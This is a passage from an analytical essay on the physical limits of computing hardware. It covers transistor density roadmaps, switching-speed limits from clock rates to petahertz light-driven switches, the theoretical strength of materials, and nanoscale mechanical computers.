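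Over roughly four years, A14 and A13 together would make logic about 1.3 times as dense as it is in N2. At this rate, density doubles about every ten years, rather than every two years as it once did under Moore's law.

Engineers have predicted the end of shrinking before. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reports an earlier IRDS forecast that the pitches and row height would keep shrinking only until about 2024. The 2020 edition moved the date to about 2028 and forecast no room for further shrinking in two dimensions after 2031. The forecasters were too pessimistic about density, which is still rising, but more accurate about the pitches. Intel's gate pitch has stayed at 50 nm, and most of its recent density gains came from shorter rows.

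The longest public roadmap comes from imec, a Belgian research institute that works with all the leading chipmakers. Its 2022 version moved first to stacked transistors (CFETs) and finally to channels a few atoms thick, ending with a process called A2 in about 2036. A2 nominally means 0.2 nm, less than the width of a silicon atom, but imec expected the wire pitch to level off at 12 to 16 nm. Ohara notes that imec has since dropped an intermediate transistor design from its plans, and that TSMC now also seems likely to go straight from wrap-around gates to CFETs. Both roadmaps therefore rely increasingly on building upward.

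### Width, area and volume

How much smaller transistors can get depends on whether we measure length, area or volume. A transistor that fit into a square 5 nm on a side, including its contacts and insulation, would be far smaller than any in existing plans, but a cube of silicon 5 nm on a side still contains about 6,000 atoms. The transistor would probably have to stand upright, so that the length of its channel took up height instead of area.

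Today's transistor takes up a square about 57 nm on a side, based on TechInsights' estimate for N2. The future one would be about one-eleventh as wide. Its area would be 25 nm² instead of 3,200 nm², so about 130 times as many would fit on the same chip. If density keeps doubling every ten years, reaching that level would take about 70 years.

Current chips have a single layer of transistors under many layers of wiring. Suppose manufacturers could build transistors in stacked layers, each 1 micrometre thick including its wires. A block 0.1 millimetres thick, about the thickness of a sheet of paper, would hold 100 layers. With 5 nm transistors in every layer, the block would have about 13,000 times as many transistors as a current chip.

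| Measure | Today | Assumed future | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a silicon gate | 12 nm | 5 nm | 2.4 times (0.4 orders of magnitude) |
| Width per transistor | 57 nm | 5 nm | 11 times (1.1 orders) |
| Area per transistor | 3,200 nm² | 25 nm² | 130 times (2.1 orders) |
| Transistors in a block 0.1 mm thick | 1 layer | 100 layers at the smaller size | 13,000 times (4.1 orders) |

The sceptics are right that a silicon gate's length can shrink by little more than a factor of two. The other rows are upper limits, and known methods would get only a small part of the way to them. The largest obstacle is wiring. A 5 nm transistor would need wires only 2 or 3 nm wide, and copper wires that narrow would be almost all lining. With the smallest gate pitch that IRDS considered practical, and with stacking that halved the height of each row of transistors, the 8,000 nm² that a pair of transistors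 now takes up in 18A would shrink to about 3,000 nm², a gain of about 2.6 times. Epoch AI cites a more optimistic analysis by the writer Veedrac, who thought gains of 20 to 100 times were probably achievable, depending on how well stacking works.

Stacking already works for storage. Flash memory manufacturers were producing chips with 96 layers of cells in 2020, and IRDS suggested that 256 might be possible. Logic is harder to stack because its transistors need far more wiring between them. They also switch much more often, so cooling could limit how many layers can run at once. TSMC plans to offer stacks of finished A14 chips in 2029. Stacking finished chips avoids building one layer of transistors on top of another, but it leaves the layers much farther apart.

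Stacking is also a more expensive way to add transistors than shrinking them. When transistors shrink, manufacturers can make more of them at once on the same wafer. Each extra layer of logic needs its own series of manufacturing steps, and any of those steps can introduce defects. A hundred layers might therefore cost nearly a hundred times as much as one, unless manufacturers could make many layers together, as they do with flash memory.

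## How much faster switches can get

Speed figures for computer hardware differ by a factor of almost a million because they measure different things. A clock rate is for a whole chip working in step, a switching time is for one transistor, and the fastest laboratory results are for one current in one device, often with no second device for it to control.

### Clock cycles, transistors and laboratory switches

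Nvidia's H100 runs at a little under 2 GHz and newer AI chips are only slightly faster, so one clock cycle lasts about 500 picoseconds (a picosecond is 10⁻¹² seconds). A single transistor switches much faster. *The Search for New Information Processing Technologies* (Cavin and Zhirnov, 2005) gives the chip industry's projections of a transistor's own delay as 0.39 picoseconds for 2010 and 0.11 picoseconds for 2018. The 2018 figure is optimistic for today's chips because it assumed gates 7 nm long, and it covers only a bare transistor driving another like itself. A logic gate in a working circuit also has to drive wires, which raises its delay to several picoseconds.

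The table compares these times with one vibration of a carbon–carbon bond, which takes about 30 femtoseconds.

| Event | Time | Number of bond vibrations |
|---|---|---|
| One clock cycle of an AI chip at 2 GHz | 500 picoseconds | 17,000 |
| One logic gate driving a short wire | about 6 picoseconds | 200 |
| One bare transistor (projection for 2018) | 0.11 picoseconds | 4 |
| Light making an insulator conduct (2022) | 1.4 femtoseconds | 1/20 |
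| Light-driven current falling in graphene (2025) | 0.63 femtoseconds | 1/50 |

Some laboratory devices already switch on the timescale of chemical bond vibrations, and a bare transistor comes close. The laboratory devices can be faster than a bond vibration because they move only electrons. A working chip's clock cycle, however, is about 10,000 times longer than a bond vibration.

Press reports sometimes confuse these speeds. Kundu's *Researchers built a switch 1,000 times faster than today's AI chips* describes a magnetic memory device from the University of Tokyo that changes state in response to a 40-picosecond electrical pulse. The headline figure assumes that silicon normally takes a nanosecond to switch, but a nanosecond is about two clock cycles of an AI chip, and a transistor switches faster than the magnet. Even a nanosecond is only 25 times longer than the pulse, not 1,000 times.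 Tom's Hardware's *Laser-driven spintronic memory device switches 1,000 times faster than DRAM* makes a fairer comparison, with a computer's main memory, which takes tens of nanoseconds to respond.

### What sets the switching time

Electrons drift through a silicon transistor's channel at no more than about 10⁵ metres per second, because they keep colliding with vibrating atoms. At that speed, they take 0.12 picoseconds to cross a 12 nm channel and 0.05 picoseconds to cross a 5 nm one. These figures are rough, because some electrons cross very short channels without a collision and travel faster. Tunnelling stops silicon channels from shrinking much below 5 nm, so shortening them from 12 nm can cut the crossing time by little more than half.

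The transistor also has to charge whatever it drives. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V with a current I takes a time

t = CV/I.

The 2018 projection assumed a 0.7-volt supply and a current of 2.19 milliamperes per micrometre of transistor width. A transistor 0.1 micrometres wide would then supply about 0.22 milliamperes, and its own gate would have a capacitance of about 0.034 femtofarads. A typical wire on a chip has about 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre of length, so a wire only 10 micrometres long adds 2 femtofarads. Charging it takes

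(2 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 0.7) / (2.2 × 10⁻⁴) = 6.4 × 10⁻¹² seconds,

or 6.4 picoseconds, nearly 60 times the delay of the bare transistor. A wider transistor would supply more current, but it would also be a heavier load for the gate before it. Most of the delay in a real circuit therefore comes from the wiring, and a faster transistor with the same current would not reduce it.

About 80 delays of this length would fit into one clock cycle. Real chains of gates are shorter because some gates drive longer wires or several other gates, and designers leave a safety margin. Designers can raise the clock rate by dividing a calculation into more stages with fewer gates in each. But the calculation still passes through the same gates, so each result takes as long as before, plus the time to store the intermediate values.

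A circuit runs much more slowly than its individual transistors can switch. Cavin and Zhirnov's table of devices, from the 2003 industry roadmap, lists a switching speed of 700 GHz for a transistor but only 30 GHz for a circuit built from such transistors. Commercial processors have stayed far below even 30 GHz because of heat.

### Why clock rates stalled

The power that a CMOS chip uses for switching is

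P = αCV²f,

where α is the fraction of the circuitry that switches in a typical cycle, C is the total capacitance, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock rate. Charging a capacitance and then discharging it turns an energy of CV² into heat, and the other two factors count how often this happens.

For three decades, chipmakers could raise the clock rate without making chips hotter. Theis (2007), in *Metrology and Precision for Nanoscale Manufacturing*, summarises the method, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. They proposed shrinking every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor. With a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit on the chip and each can switch 1.4 times as fast. The capacitance of each transistor falls by a factor of 1.4 and V² by a factor of 2. The heat from each square millimetre therefore changes by

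2 × 1.4 × (1/1.4) × (1/2) = 1,

which means that it stays the same. If the voltage does not fall, the last factor disappears and the heat doubles with each generation.

Voltages stopped falling at this rate in the early 2000s because transistors leak. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, and if designers lower the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold, the transistor slows down. But a lower threshold increases the thermal leakage through the transistor when it is off. At room temperature, this leakage grows at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts the threshold drops, so lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts can multiply leakage by nearly 50. The 60-millivolt figure depends on temperature (it is kT ln 10 divided by the electron's charge), and making an ordinary transistor smaller does not change it.

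Gate insulators had also become so thin, at about 1.2 nm, that electrons tunnelled through them. Theis notes that a defect of a single atom could raise the leakage at that spot by a factor of 10 to 100. Chipmakers solved this problem by switching to insulating materials that can be thicker without weakening the gate's control over the channel, but these materials did not change the 60-millivolt rule.

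The industry expected supply voltages to fall only from 1.0 volts in 2010 to 0.7 volts in 2018. That would halve V² over a period in which Moore's law would have multiplied density by 16. Cooling also had little room to improve. Cavin and Zhirnov report projections of 155 to 205 watts per square centimetre for high-performance chips, and consider several hundred watts per square centimetre close to the most that anyone can remove from a flat solid surface. The best experimental cooler on their list removed 790 watts per square centimetre.

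By 2007, clock speeds were well below the trend that forecasters had extrapolated in 2004. Theis attributed the shortfall to the cost of cooling, so it is not evidence that transistors had reached a limit on speed. In projections for the same period, the delay of a bare transistor fell by more than a factor of three.

Designers have even less reason to raise clock rates in AI chips than in other processors, because neural networks divide easily into parallel calculations. At a fixed voltage, a 1-kilowatt chip that went from 2 GHz to 20 GHz would draw 10 kilowatts. Slower circuits can also work at a lower voltage. Two processing units running at half speed and 80 percent of the original voltage do the same work as one unit at full speed, for 64 percent of the power. Designers therefore usually get more from extra units than from a faster clock. Still, clock rates have not completely stopped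 rising, and Nvidia raised the rate of its Rubin chips by 25 percent.

### The quantum limit for a single switch

The link between energy and speed that Lloyd used to find a ceiling for a whole computer also applies to one switch. In terms of Planck's constant h, the Margolus–Levitin minimum for one switch is

t = h/4E,

where h is 4.14 × 10⁻¹⁵ electronvolt-seconds and E is the average energy of the switch above its lowest possible energy. For a switch with 1 eV, the minimum is 1.03 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, or about one femtosecond.

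| Energy of the switch | Minimum switching time |
|---|---|
| 0.018 eV (Landauer limit at room temperature) | 58 femtoseconds |
| 1 eV | 1.0 femtosecond |
| 3.6 eV (one carbon–carbon bond) | 0.29 femtoseconds |
| 12 eV (one transistor, in the 2003 roadmap) | 0.08 femtoseconds |

The minimum switching time at the Landauer limit is a little longer than Kumar's 40 femtoseconds because Kumar used a simpler form of the uncertainty principle. A switch needs the energy in the formula only while it changes state and could recover it afterwards, so the bound doesn't set a minimum for the heat a switch gives off.

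A 1 eV switch at this limit would be about 30 times faster than a bond vibration and 500,000 times faster than the clock of an AI chip. Present transistors already use enough energy that the bound would let them switch even faster. At 12 eV, even the projected delay of 0.11 picoseconds is more than 1,000 times the minimum set by the bound. The bound describes a system that passes directly from one quantum state to another, but in a transistor, dozens of electrons have to travel through the channel, and most collide with something on the way. More energy would not fix that, so for transistors the bound is a loose limit in Markov's sense.

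### Terahertz transistors and superconducting circuits

A logic device has to do more than switch quickly. According to Theis, it must also produce an output strong enough to drive other devices, restore weakened signals to a clean 0 or 1, and tolerate noise. He concluded in 2007 that nothing smaller or faster than a field-effect transistor, the kind used in CMOS chips, could reliably control another device.

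The fastest transistors use compounds of indium, in which electrons are lighter than in silicon. In 2015 Xiaobing Mei and colleagues at Northrop Grumman reported an amplifier that worked at 1 terahertz (10¹² cycles per second), made from indium phosphide transistors with gates 25 nm long. The terahertz signal controlled the current in each of ten successive stages and came out about eight times as powerful, a gain of only 23 percent per stage. A logic gate needs much more amplification, because it has to switch a current fully on and off and drive several other gates. Indium phosphide transistors are useful in radio equipment and scientific instruments, but at a terahertz they amplify too little for logic.

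Carbon nanotubes may reach similar speeds. According to Theis, an IBM nanotube transistor with a 65 nm gate would stop amplifying current at 800 GHz. The calculation includes only the capacitance of the gate, so a nanotube circuit with real wires would be slower, as silicon circuits are.

Superconducting logic is the main exception to Theis's conclusion about speed. Its switch is a Josephson junction, a thin barrier between two superconductors that carries current without resistance up to a critical value. When the current exceeds that value, the junction produces a voltage pulse about a picosecond long. A pulse within a given time slot stands for 1, and no pulse stands for 0. Engineers call this rapid single flux quantum (RSFQ) logic because the area of every pulse is one quantum of magnetic flux, or 2.07 millivolts times one picosecond.

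In 1999 Wei Chen and colleagues at Stony Brook University reported an RSFQ circuit that worked at up to 770 GHz. It was a flip-flop, a one-bit memory that changes state with each incoming pulse and sends out one pulse for every two it receives. No instrument could follow the individual pulses, but every pulse has the same area, so the average voltage is proportional to the number of pulses per second. At 770 GHz it is 1.6 millivolts at the input and half that at the output.

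This circuit was a single element, and it worked only at a few degrees above absolute zero. Complete superconducting processors have run at tens of gigahertz, which is still faster than silicon. Their main weakness is density. Cavin and Zhirnov list one million RSFQ elements per square centimetre, compared with three billion transistors for CMOS. They multiply density by circuit speed to get the number of switching events each square centimetre could perform per second. CMOS scores 86 on this measure and RSFQ scores 0.4, a difference of more than 200 times. Present silicon chips have about ten times the transistor density used in that comparison but less than a tenth of the circuit speed, so their score would be about the same.

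### Switching with light

Visible light oscillates several hundred trillion times per second, and its electric field can push electrons back and forth at the same rate. Researchers have used this to control currents within about a femtosecond. They call this work petahertz electronics (a petahertz is 10¹⁵ cycles per second).

**The petahertz limit.** Ossiander, Golyari and colleagues (2022), in *The speed limit of optoelectronics*, used an ultraviolet pulse to free electrons in lithium fluoride, a very good insulator, within about 1.4 femtoseconds, so that it could conduct. The electric field of a second pulse, of visible light, then pushed the electrons sideways, which produced a current in two electrodes on the surface.

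The limit arises because a shorter pulse of light necessarily contains a wider range of photon energies. Electrons in a crystal can have energies only within certain bands, and an electron that reaches a higher band may move against the field's force. Ossiander told Physics World that this is "of course terrible for the switching performance". The team calculated that, to avoid it, the switching time multiplied by half the width of the lowest empty band has to exceed 3.66 electronvolt-femtoseconds. In lithium fluoride this band is 6.2 eV wide, so the shortest time is 3.66/3.1, or 1.2 femtoseconds. The team concluded that such devices could work at up to about 1 petahertz. A material with a band half as wide would be limited to half the speed.

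This crystal turns on much faster than it turns off. The freed electrons stay free for about half a picosecond, more than 300 times as long as it takes to free them, so a real device would have to clear them out before the next pulse. The team also had to average over many pulses to detect the current. According to LMU's *Breakthrough of the Year 2022*, the equipment that drives the switch is the size of an apartment.

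Boolakee, Heide and colleagues made a logic gate from a strip of graphene between two gold electrodes (*Light-field control of real and virtual charge carriers*, 2022). The inputs were two 6-femtosecond laser pulses, each carrying one bit in its phase, which is the position of the wave's peaks relative to the middle of the pulse. One pulse set electrons moving through the graphene, while the other displaced electrons at the edge of the gold. The two resulting currents added up or cancelled out, depending on the phases.

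The team measured currents of +4, +1, −4 and −6 picoamperes for the four possible pairs of inputs. They counted anything above +2 as a 1 and everything else as a 0, which makes the device a NOR gate. Any digital circuit can be built from NOR gates alone if each gate can drive the next. One of these gates cannot drive another, because its inputs are phases of light and its output is an electric current. Boolakee told Physics World (*Logic gate breaks speed record*) that light could make electronics roughly 10,000 times faster than computer chips, but described the gate as a demonstration of the principle.

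The output is also far too weak. The laser fired 80 million times per second, so a current of 4 picoamperes amounts to about a third of an electron per pulse. Although the electrons responded within femtoseconds, the team measured for seven seconds, or more than 500 million pulses, to obtain each data point.

In *Light-induced quantum tunnelling current in graphene* (2024; journal version 2025), Sennary, Shah and colleagues put a silicon junction between two pieces of graphene and used laser pulses 6.5 femtoseconds long to make electrons tunnel through it. They split each pulse in two and varied the delay between the halves. Changing the delay by 630 attoseconds (0.63 femtoseconds) cut the current from 29 nanoamperes to less than 1.

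The light had a wavelength of 750 nm, so one oscillation lasted 2.5 femtoseconds. The wave takes a quarter of that time, 625 attoseconds, to go from its peak to zero, which is close to the team's figure of 630 attoseconds. The result shows that the current follows the light wave, as the team's simulations also indicate. The team calculated a rate of 1.6 quadrillion switches per second by dividing one second by 630 attoseconds, but the experiment did not show a device turning on and off independently at that rate. The measurement is also an average over many pairs of pulses, and the team acknowledges that interference between the two beams contributed slightly to the signal.

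The signal is about nine million electrons per pair of pulses, much stronger than in the earlier graphene gate, and the device works in ordinary air. Sennary and colleagues also used it for logic, with the laser as one input and a constant voltage as the other. When the two currents were equal and opposite, the output was zero, as in an XOR gate with both inputs on. This logic ran at the laser's rate of 20,000 pulses per second, 100,000 times slower than an AI chip's clock.

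Energy is another obstacle. The field strength, pulse length and laser spot size imply that each pulse delivers roughly 10 nanojoules, several billion times what a transistor uses to switch. Most of that light misses the electrons involved in switching, and a smaller device could use less energy by using a much narrower beam. The field strength is harder to reduce. The graphene and lithium fluoride experiments used fields of about 1 to 2.5 volts per nanometre, whereas a transistor with 0.7 volts across a 12 nm channel has an average field of about 0.06 volts per nanometre.

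### Work since then

*Ultrafast Current Switching from Quantum Geometry in Semimetals* (Kim, Kim and Rhim, 2026) proposes a way to switch current quickly with weak electric fields. In an ordinary conductor, the current builds up as electrons accelerate and collide, which delays switching by 0.1 to 1 picosecond. In certain semimetals, the field would instead create mobile charges that carry the full current almost at once. The simulated fields are only a few kilovolts per centimetre, thousands of times weaker than in the light-driven experiments. So far this is theory, and the simulated device has only two terminals, with no gate through which a separate signal could control the current.

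One of their candidate materials is bilayer graphene, two sheets of carbon, each one atom thick. Chan, Kim and Yao (2026), in *Coherent Control of High-Order Lightwave Currents in Gate-Tunable Bilayer Graphene*, steered currents in it with pairs of terahertz pulses, each a single oscillation long. By adjusting the pulses, they could change the size of the current and reverse its direction in less than one oscillation. An oscillation at 1 terahertz lasts a picosecond, so this speed is closer to that of an ordinary transistor than to that of the petahertz devices. The experiment used strong fields, so it does not test the prediction about weak ones. It also controlled a single device with external pulses and did not connect it to another.

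The main remaining task is connecting devices. In *Compact Circuit Models for Nanoantenna-Based Lightwave Electronics*, Bechhofer, Ritzkowsky and colleagues (2026) say that petahertz computing still needs multi-step logic, memory and a way to pass data between devices, and they blame a lack of design tools. Their own devices are gold triangles 200 nm long, whose tips release electrons across a 40 nm gap when laser light strikes them. Simulating the fields around such a structure takes hours, but their simplified circuit model takes seconds. They have checked the model against full field simulations but have only proposed the experiment that would test how charge passes between devices. Even with better design tools, the devices would still need a laser.

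The remaining margin in speed depends on which kind of hardware replaces a 2 GHz chip:

| Hardware | Speed | Margin over a 2 GHz clock |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon circuits, as the 2003 roadmap envisaged them | 30 GHz | 15 times (1.2 orders of magnitude) |
| Superconducting flip-flop | 770 GHz | 390 times (2.6 orders) |
| Light-driven currents in a solid | about 1 petahertz | 500,000 times (5.7 orders) |

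The lower two rows compare the speed of a single element with the clock speed of a whole chip, so they overstate what a complete computer could gain. Only the top row describes circuits of a kind that factories can already make. At today's voltages, running a chip 15 times faster would also produce 15 times as much heat.

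## What material strength limits

Judging by the energy of a carbon bond, flawless carbon could withstand a stress on the order of 100 gigapascals (GPa). Materials scientists usually estimate theoretical strength from stiffness instead, because stiffness is easy to measure. Strain is the fraction by which a material stretches, and stiffness (Young's modulus, E) is stress divided by strain while the strain is small. Diamond has a stiffness of about 1,100 GPa, so a stress of 11 GPa stretches it by about 1 percent.

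### How strong a flawless solid could be

A solid fails when planes of atoms either pull apart or slide over one another, and each kind of failure has its own estimate.

**Pulling apart.** As two planes separate, the stress between them rises, reaches a peak and dies away. Half a sine wave is a reasonable approximation:

σ = σₘₐₓ sin(2πx/λ),

where x is the extra separation and the attraction vanishes at x = λ/2. For small separations the stress must match the material's ordinary stiffness, σ = Ex/a, where a is the normal distance between the planes. This gives σₘₐₓ = Eλ/2πa. The work done on each unit of area, σₘₐₓλ/π, must also supply the energy of two new surfaces, 2γ. Eliminating λ leaves

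σₘₐₓ = √(Eγ/a).

For silicon, with a stiffness E of 170 GPa, a surface energy γ of 1.2 joules per square metre and an atomic spacing a of 0.235 nm, the formula gives a strength of about 30 GPa, or a sixth of the stiffness. For diamond it gives nearly 200 GPa. The formula treats the stress between separating atoms as a sine wave, which overestimates the peak. Detailed simulations of silicon give 17 to 19 GPa, so a tenth of the stiffness is a better rule of thumb.

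Yakov Frenkel made a similar estimate in 1926 for planes of atoms sliding past each other. The resistance repeats each time the atoms move by one atomic spacing b, so he modelled it as a sine wave with period b. For a small displacement x, the stress is Gx/h, where G is the shear modulus (the stiffness against sliding) and h is the distance between the planes. The peak stress is therefore Gb/(2πh), or about G/2π when b and h are similar. In most metals G is about 0.4 times E, so the estimate is about a sixteenth of E. For copper it is nearly 8 GPa.

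### Why ordinary materials are weaker

A soft copper crystal starts to slide at about 1 megapascal, thousands of times below Frenkel's estimate. It slides so easily because real crystals contain dislocations, lines where a plane of atoms ends partway through the crystal. Near a dislocation, the atoms can shift one row at a time, which takes far less force than moving a whole plane at once. Similarly, pushing a wrinkle across a heavy carpet takes less force than dragging the whole carpet.

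Brittle materials such as glass and diamond fail through cracks. A crack concentrates stress at its tip, where the bonds can reach their breaking point while the rest of the material carries a light load. In 1921 the engineer Alan Griffith calculated the stress at which a crack of depth c starts to grow:

σ = √(2Eγ/πc).

A crack of depth c reduces a brittle solid's strength to about √(2a/πc) of its flawless value, where a is the spacing between atomic planes. With planes 0.25 nm apart, a crack 1 micrometre deep makes the material about 80 times weaker, and a crack 10 nm deep makes it about 8 times weaker. Very thin samples can be much stronger than thick ones because they have no room for deep cracks.

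Griffith tested this by breaking thinner and thinner glass fibres. He extrapolated to the radius of an atom and got a strength of about a ninth of the stiffness. The review *The Mechanical Properties of Nanowires* describes the same gap in terms of strain. Crystals normally stretch elastically by no more than 0.2 to 0.3 percent, but perfect ones should reach around 10 percent.

### Tests on nearly perfect samples

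Lee, Wei and colleagues (2008), in *Measurement of the Elastic Properties and Intrinsic Strength of Monolayer Graphene*, laid graphene over round wells in silicon, 1 or 1.5 micrometres wide, and pushed a diamond tip into 23 of the suspended sheets until they broke. The average breaking force was about 1.8 micronewtons with a tip of 16.5 nm radius and 2.9 micronewtons with one of 27.5 nm. The force did not depend on the width of the well, which suggests that the sheets failed directly under the tip. It also varied little between sheets, whereas random flaws would have produced a wide spread.

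The team had to calculate the stress from the force, using a model in which graphene becomes less stiff as it stretches. This gave a strength of 130 GPa, with an uncertainty of 10 GPa, at a strain of 25 percent. A model with constant stiffness would have given about 164 GPa. After the team fitted its model to the results for the small tip, the model predicted the force for the large tip to within 1 percent. Simulations by other researchers had put the strength of perfect graphene at 118 to 121 GPa.

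Diamond has come just as close to its limit. In 2018 Amit Banerjee and colleagues bent diamond needles to a strain of about 9 percent without breaking them. A year later, *Approaching diamond’s theoretical elasticity and strength limits* reported a strain of 13.4 percent and a stress of 125 GPa for needles 60 nm thick. The results varied with needle thickness and crystal orientation, and surface condition largely determined when a needle broke. Silicon wires a few tens of nanometres thick have reached strains up to 16 percent and stresses of about 20 GPa, although other wires in the nanowire review broke at 6.5 percent.

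### From needles to cables

Long samples are harder to make without flaws. A single carbon nanotube, a rolled-up sheet of graphene, can withstand more than 100 GPa. According to Physics Today's *Carbon nanotubes share the load* (2018), mass-produced nanotubes usually form a jumble of short, flawed tubes with a small fraction of that strength.

A group at Tsinghua University grew nearly flawless tubes several centimetres long, in bundles of up to 15. The bundles were still weaker than single tubes because some tubes were slack. If one of two identical tubes is slack by half its breaking strain, it carries only about half the load it could when the taut tube reaches its breaking point. The group fixed one end of each bundle, then repeatedly stretched and trimmed the tubes at the other end until all were equally taut.

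*Carbon nanotube bundles with tensile strength over 80 GPa* (2018) reports a strength above 80 GPa, while Physics Today gives 43 GPa for the same result. The higher figure is the load divided by the area of the carbon walls alone, while the lower one also counts the hollow space inside the tubes. The bundles were 5 to 24 times as strong as other engineering fibres by the lower figure, which puts those fibres at roughly 2 to 9 GPa. The best long fibres are still near the top of that range. The Japanese manufacturer Toray announced an 8 GPa carbon fibre in 2023, and in 2024 researchers in Beijing reported nanotube fibres that withstood 8.2 GPa under a steady pull and about 14 GPa under a sudden impact.

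| Sample | Measured strength | Theoretical strength | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphene sheet, 1 micrometre wide | 130 GPa | about 120 GPa | none |
| Silicon wire, tens of nanometres thick | 20 GPa | 17–19 GPa | none |
| Bundle of 15 nanotubes, centimetres long | 80 GPa | over 100 GPa | at least 1.3 times |
| Best long fibres | 8 GPa | about 100 GPa | 12 times (1.1 orders of magnitude) |
| Structural steel | 0.5 GPa | about 20 GPa | 40 times (1.6 orders) |

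Small samples of material have already reached the limit on strength, but bulk materials could still become 10 to 100 times stronger. Replacing structural steel with flawless carbon would increase strength by a factor of about 200.

Advocates of atomically precise manufacturing make claims in this range. The 1997 article in MIT Technology Review predicts materials more than 50 times as strong as steel of the same weight, and Foresight Institute's *From Feynman to Nanofactories* predicts 50 to 100 times. Steel wire can carry about 2 GPa. A diamond-like material that carried 50 GPa, half its theoretical strength, would be 25 times as strong as the wire and less than half as dense, which makes it about 56 times as strong for its weight. The claim is physically reasonable, but achieving that strength would require making large objects with almost no flaws.

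### Computers with moving parts

Strength affects computing speed most directly in a mechanical computer, because its parts have to start and stop without breaking. Take a rod of length L and density ρ that has to move a distance d. Pushing it from one end with acceleration α creates a stress of ρLα at that end, so the acceleration cannot exceed σ/ρL. If the rod speeds up over the first half of the distance and brakes over the second half, the shortest possible time is

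t = 2√(dL)/v, where v = √(σ/ρ).

For diamond, with a strength of 100 GPa and a density of 3,500 kilograms per cubic metre, v is about 5,300 metres per second. This speed doesn't depend on the size of the machine. Smaller parts finish their movements sooner because they travel less distance, which is why Foresight Institute expects nanometre-scale machines to work about a million times faster than human-scale ones.

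The speed of sound also limits how fast a mechanical signal can travel, since a push on one end of a rod reaches the other end as a sound wave. Sound travels at about 18,000 metres per second in diamond. Trachenko and colleagues estimated the speed of sound as the square root of the bond energy divided by the atom's mass, and derived from this an upper bound for all solids and liquids. The bound is 36,100 metres per second, the value for hydrogen, the lightest atom, and is about twice the speed in diamond. The measured speeds they collected for 133 materials are all below it. The bound ignores the effect of pressure, and the speed of sound in their simulations of solid hydrogen exceeds it above about 600 GPa. No ordinary machine would operate at such pressures, so replacing diamond with another material could at most about double the speed of a mechanical signal.

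| Length of diamond rod | Shortest time to move 1 nm | Time for the push to reach the far end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nm | 0.4 picoseconds | 0.06 picoseconds |
| 10 nm | 1.2 picoseconds | 0.6 picoseconds |
| 100 nm | 3.7 picoseconds | 5.6 picoseconds |

A part a few nanometres long needs about 0.1 to 1 picosecond to move 1 nm. That is comparable to the delay of a bare transistor, but hundreds of times longer than the quantum minimum of about 1 femtosecond for an electronic switch with an energy of 1 eV. No usable machine could reach even these times, because stiffness becomes a problem in a mechanical computer before strength does. Under 100 GPa of stress, diamond deforms by roughly 10 percent, so a 100 nm rod meant to move 1 nm would change length by several nanometres.

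The mechanical computers in *Nanosystems* use rod logic and build on Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991). Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, describes their basic switch as two knobbed sliding rods that cross at right angles. Depending on the position of one rod, its knob either blocks the other rod or lets it move. Combinations of such rods can carry out any logical operation.

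Drexler's reference design for a mechanical computer uses rods 1 nm wide, and each crossing between rods takes up about 16 cubic nanometres. The design has a million crossings in a cube 400 nm on a side, whereas an area of a "2 nm" chip the size of one face of that cube holds about 50 transistors. The mechanical computer would perform about a billion operations per second, with parts that switch in 100 picoseconds. Freitas puts the lower limit on switching time for such machines at about 50 picoseconds and expects electronic devices to be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, because electrons are so much lighter than atomic nuclei.

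*Nanomedicine, Volume I* also considers rods made of apatite, the mineral in bones and teeth, which is about 100 times weaker than diamond. These rods could withstand only a hundredth of the acceleration, so switching would take about 10 times as long, or 1 nanosecond, because switching time varies inversely with the square root of strength. By the same rule, a material twice as strong as diamond and equally dense would make the computer only about 40 percent faster.

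*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) replaces sliding rods with stiff bars that turn on pivots. The main component is a lock made of two hinged frames joined by a connecting bar. Each frame can stand upright for 0 or lean over for 1. When one frame leans, it tilts the bar, which jams the other frame, so only one can lean at a time. A second component, shaped like the beam of a pair of scales, passes motion to whichever side is free. These two components are enough to build logic and memory. A small force on one side of a lock can hold back a large force on the other, so one gate can control the next without the signal fading.

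One modelled part of a molecular gate has 120,695 atoms and measures 27 by 32 by 7 nm. If half of its mass swings 10 nm in each direction at 100 MHz, that half reaches a top speed of 6.3 metres per second, and the greatest force is 3.6 piconewtons. Breaking a single carbon–carbon bond takes about 6,000 piconewtons.

The force increases with the square of the gate's frequency, so even a single bond bearing all of it would hold up to about 4 GHz. But the team calculated a sideways stiffness of 13 newtons per metre for each joint, and at 4 GHz a joint would bend by nearly half a nanometre, about three bond lengths. Keeping the bending below 0.1 nm would limit the gate to about 2 GHz. The proposed speed of 100 MHz is well below both limits. These designs are attractive mainly because they could use very little energy, and less energy is lost to friction when the parts move slowly.

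Nobody has built a working computer from either design. Large mechanical computers do work, and the German engineer Konrad Zuse completed one, the Z1, in 1938. In 1996, researchers made a mechanical latch about 50 nm in size and operated it with the tip of a microscope. Merkle and colleagues estimate that existing methods for making tiny mechanical parts, with features 2 micrometres wide, could fit the equivalent of 2,200 transistors onto a piece of silicon 2.8 cm square, which would match the transistor count of Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971.

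Mechanical signals also travel slowly. In diamond, a signal would take more than half a microsecond to cross a chip 1 cm wide, which is over 1,000 clock cycles of a present AI chip. A large mechanical computer would therefore have to work as many small, nearly independent units.

### Stress and strain in electronic chips

In a transistor, electrons move while the atoms stay in place. The electric field across the gate's insulating layer pulls on the material with a stress of about 10 megapascals, less than a thousandth of what thin silicon wires have withstood. Switching faster at the same voltage would not increase this stress. The stresses that matter in chips come from heat and assembly.

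Copper expands about six times as much as silicon when heated. Because copper wires attached to the silicon cannot expand freely, warming a chip by 80 °C can produce a stress of about 200 megapascals. This is only about 1 percent of silicon's theoretical strength, but it is enough to deform soft copper permanently. Repeated heating and cooling can open gaps in the wires or peel layers apart, which shortens the chip's life. These failures depend far more on flaws and weak boundaries between materials than on the strength of perfect bonds.

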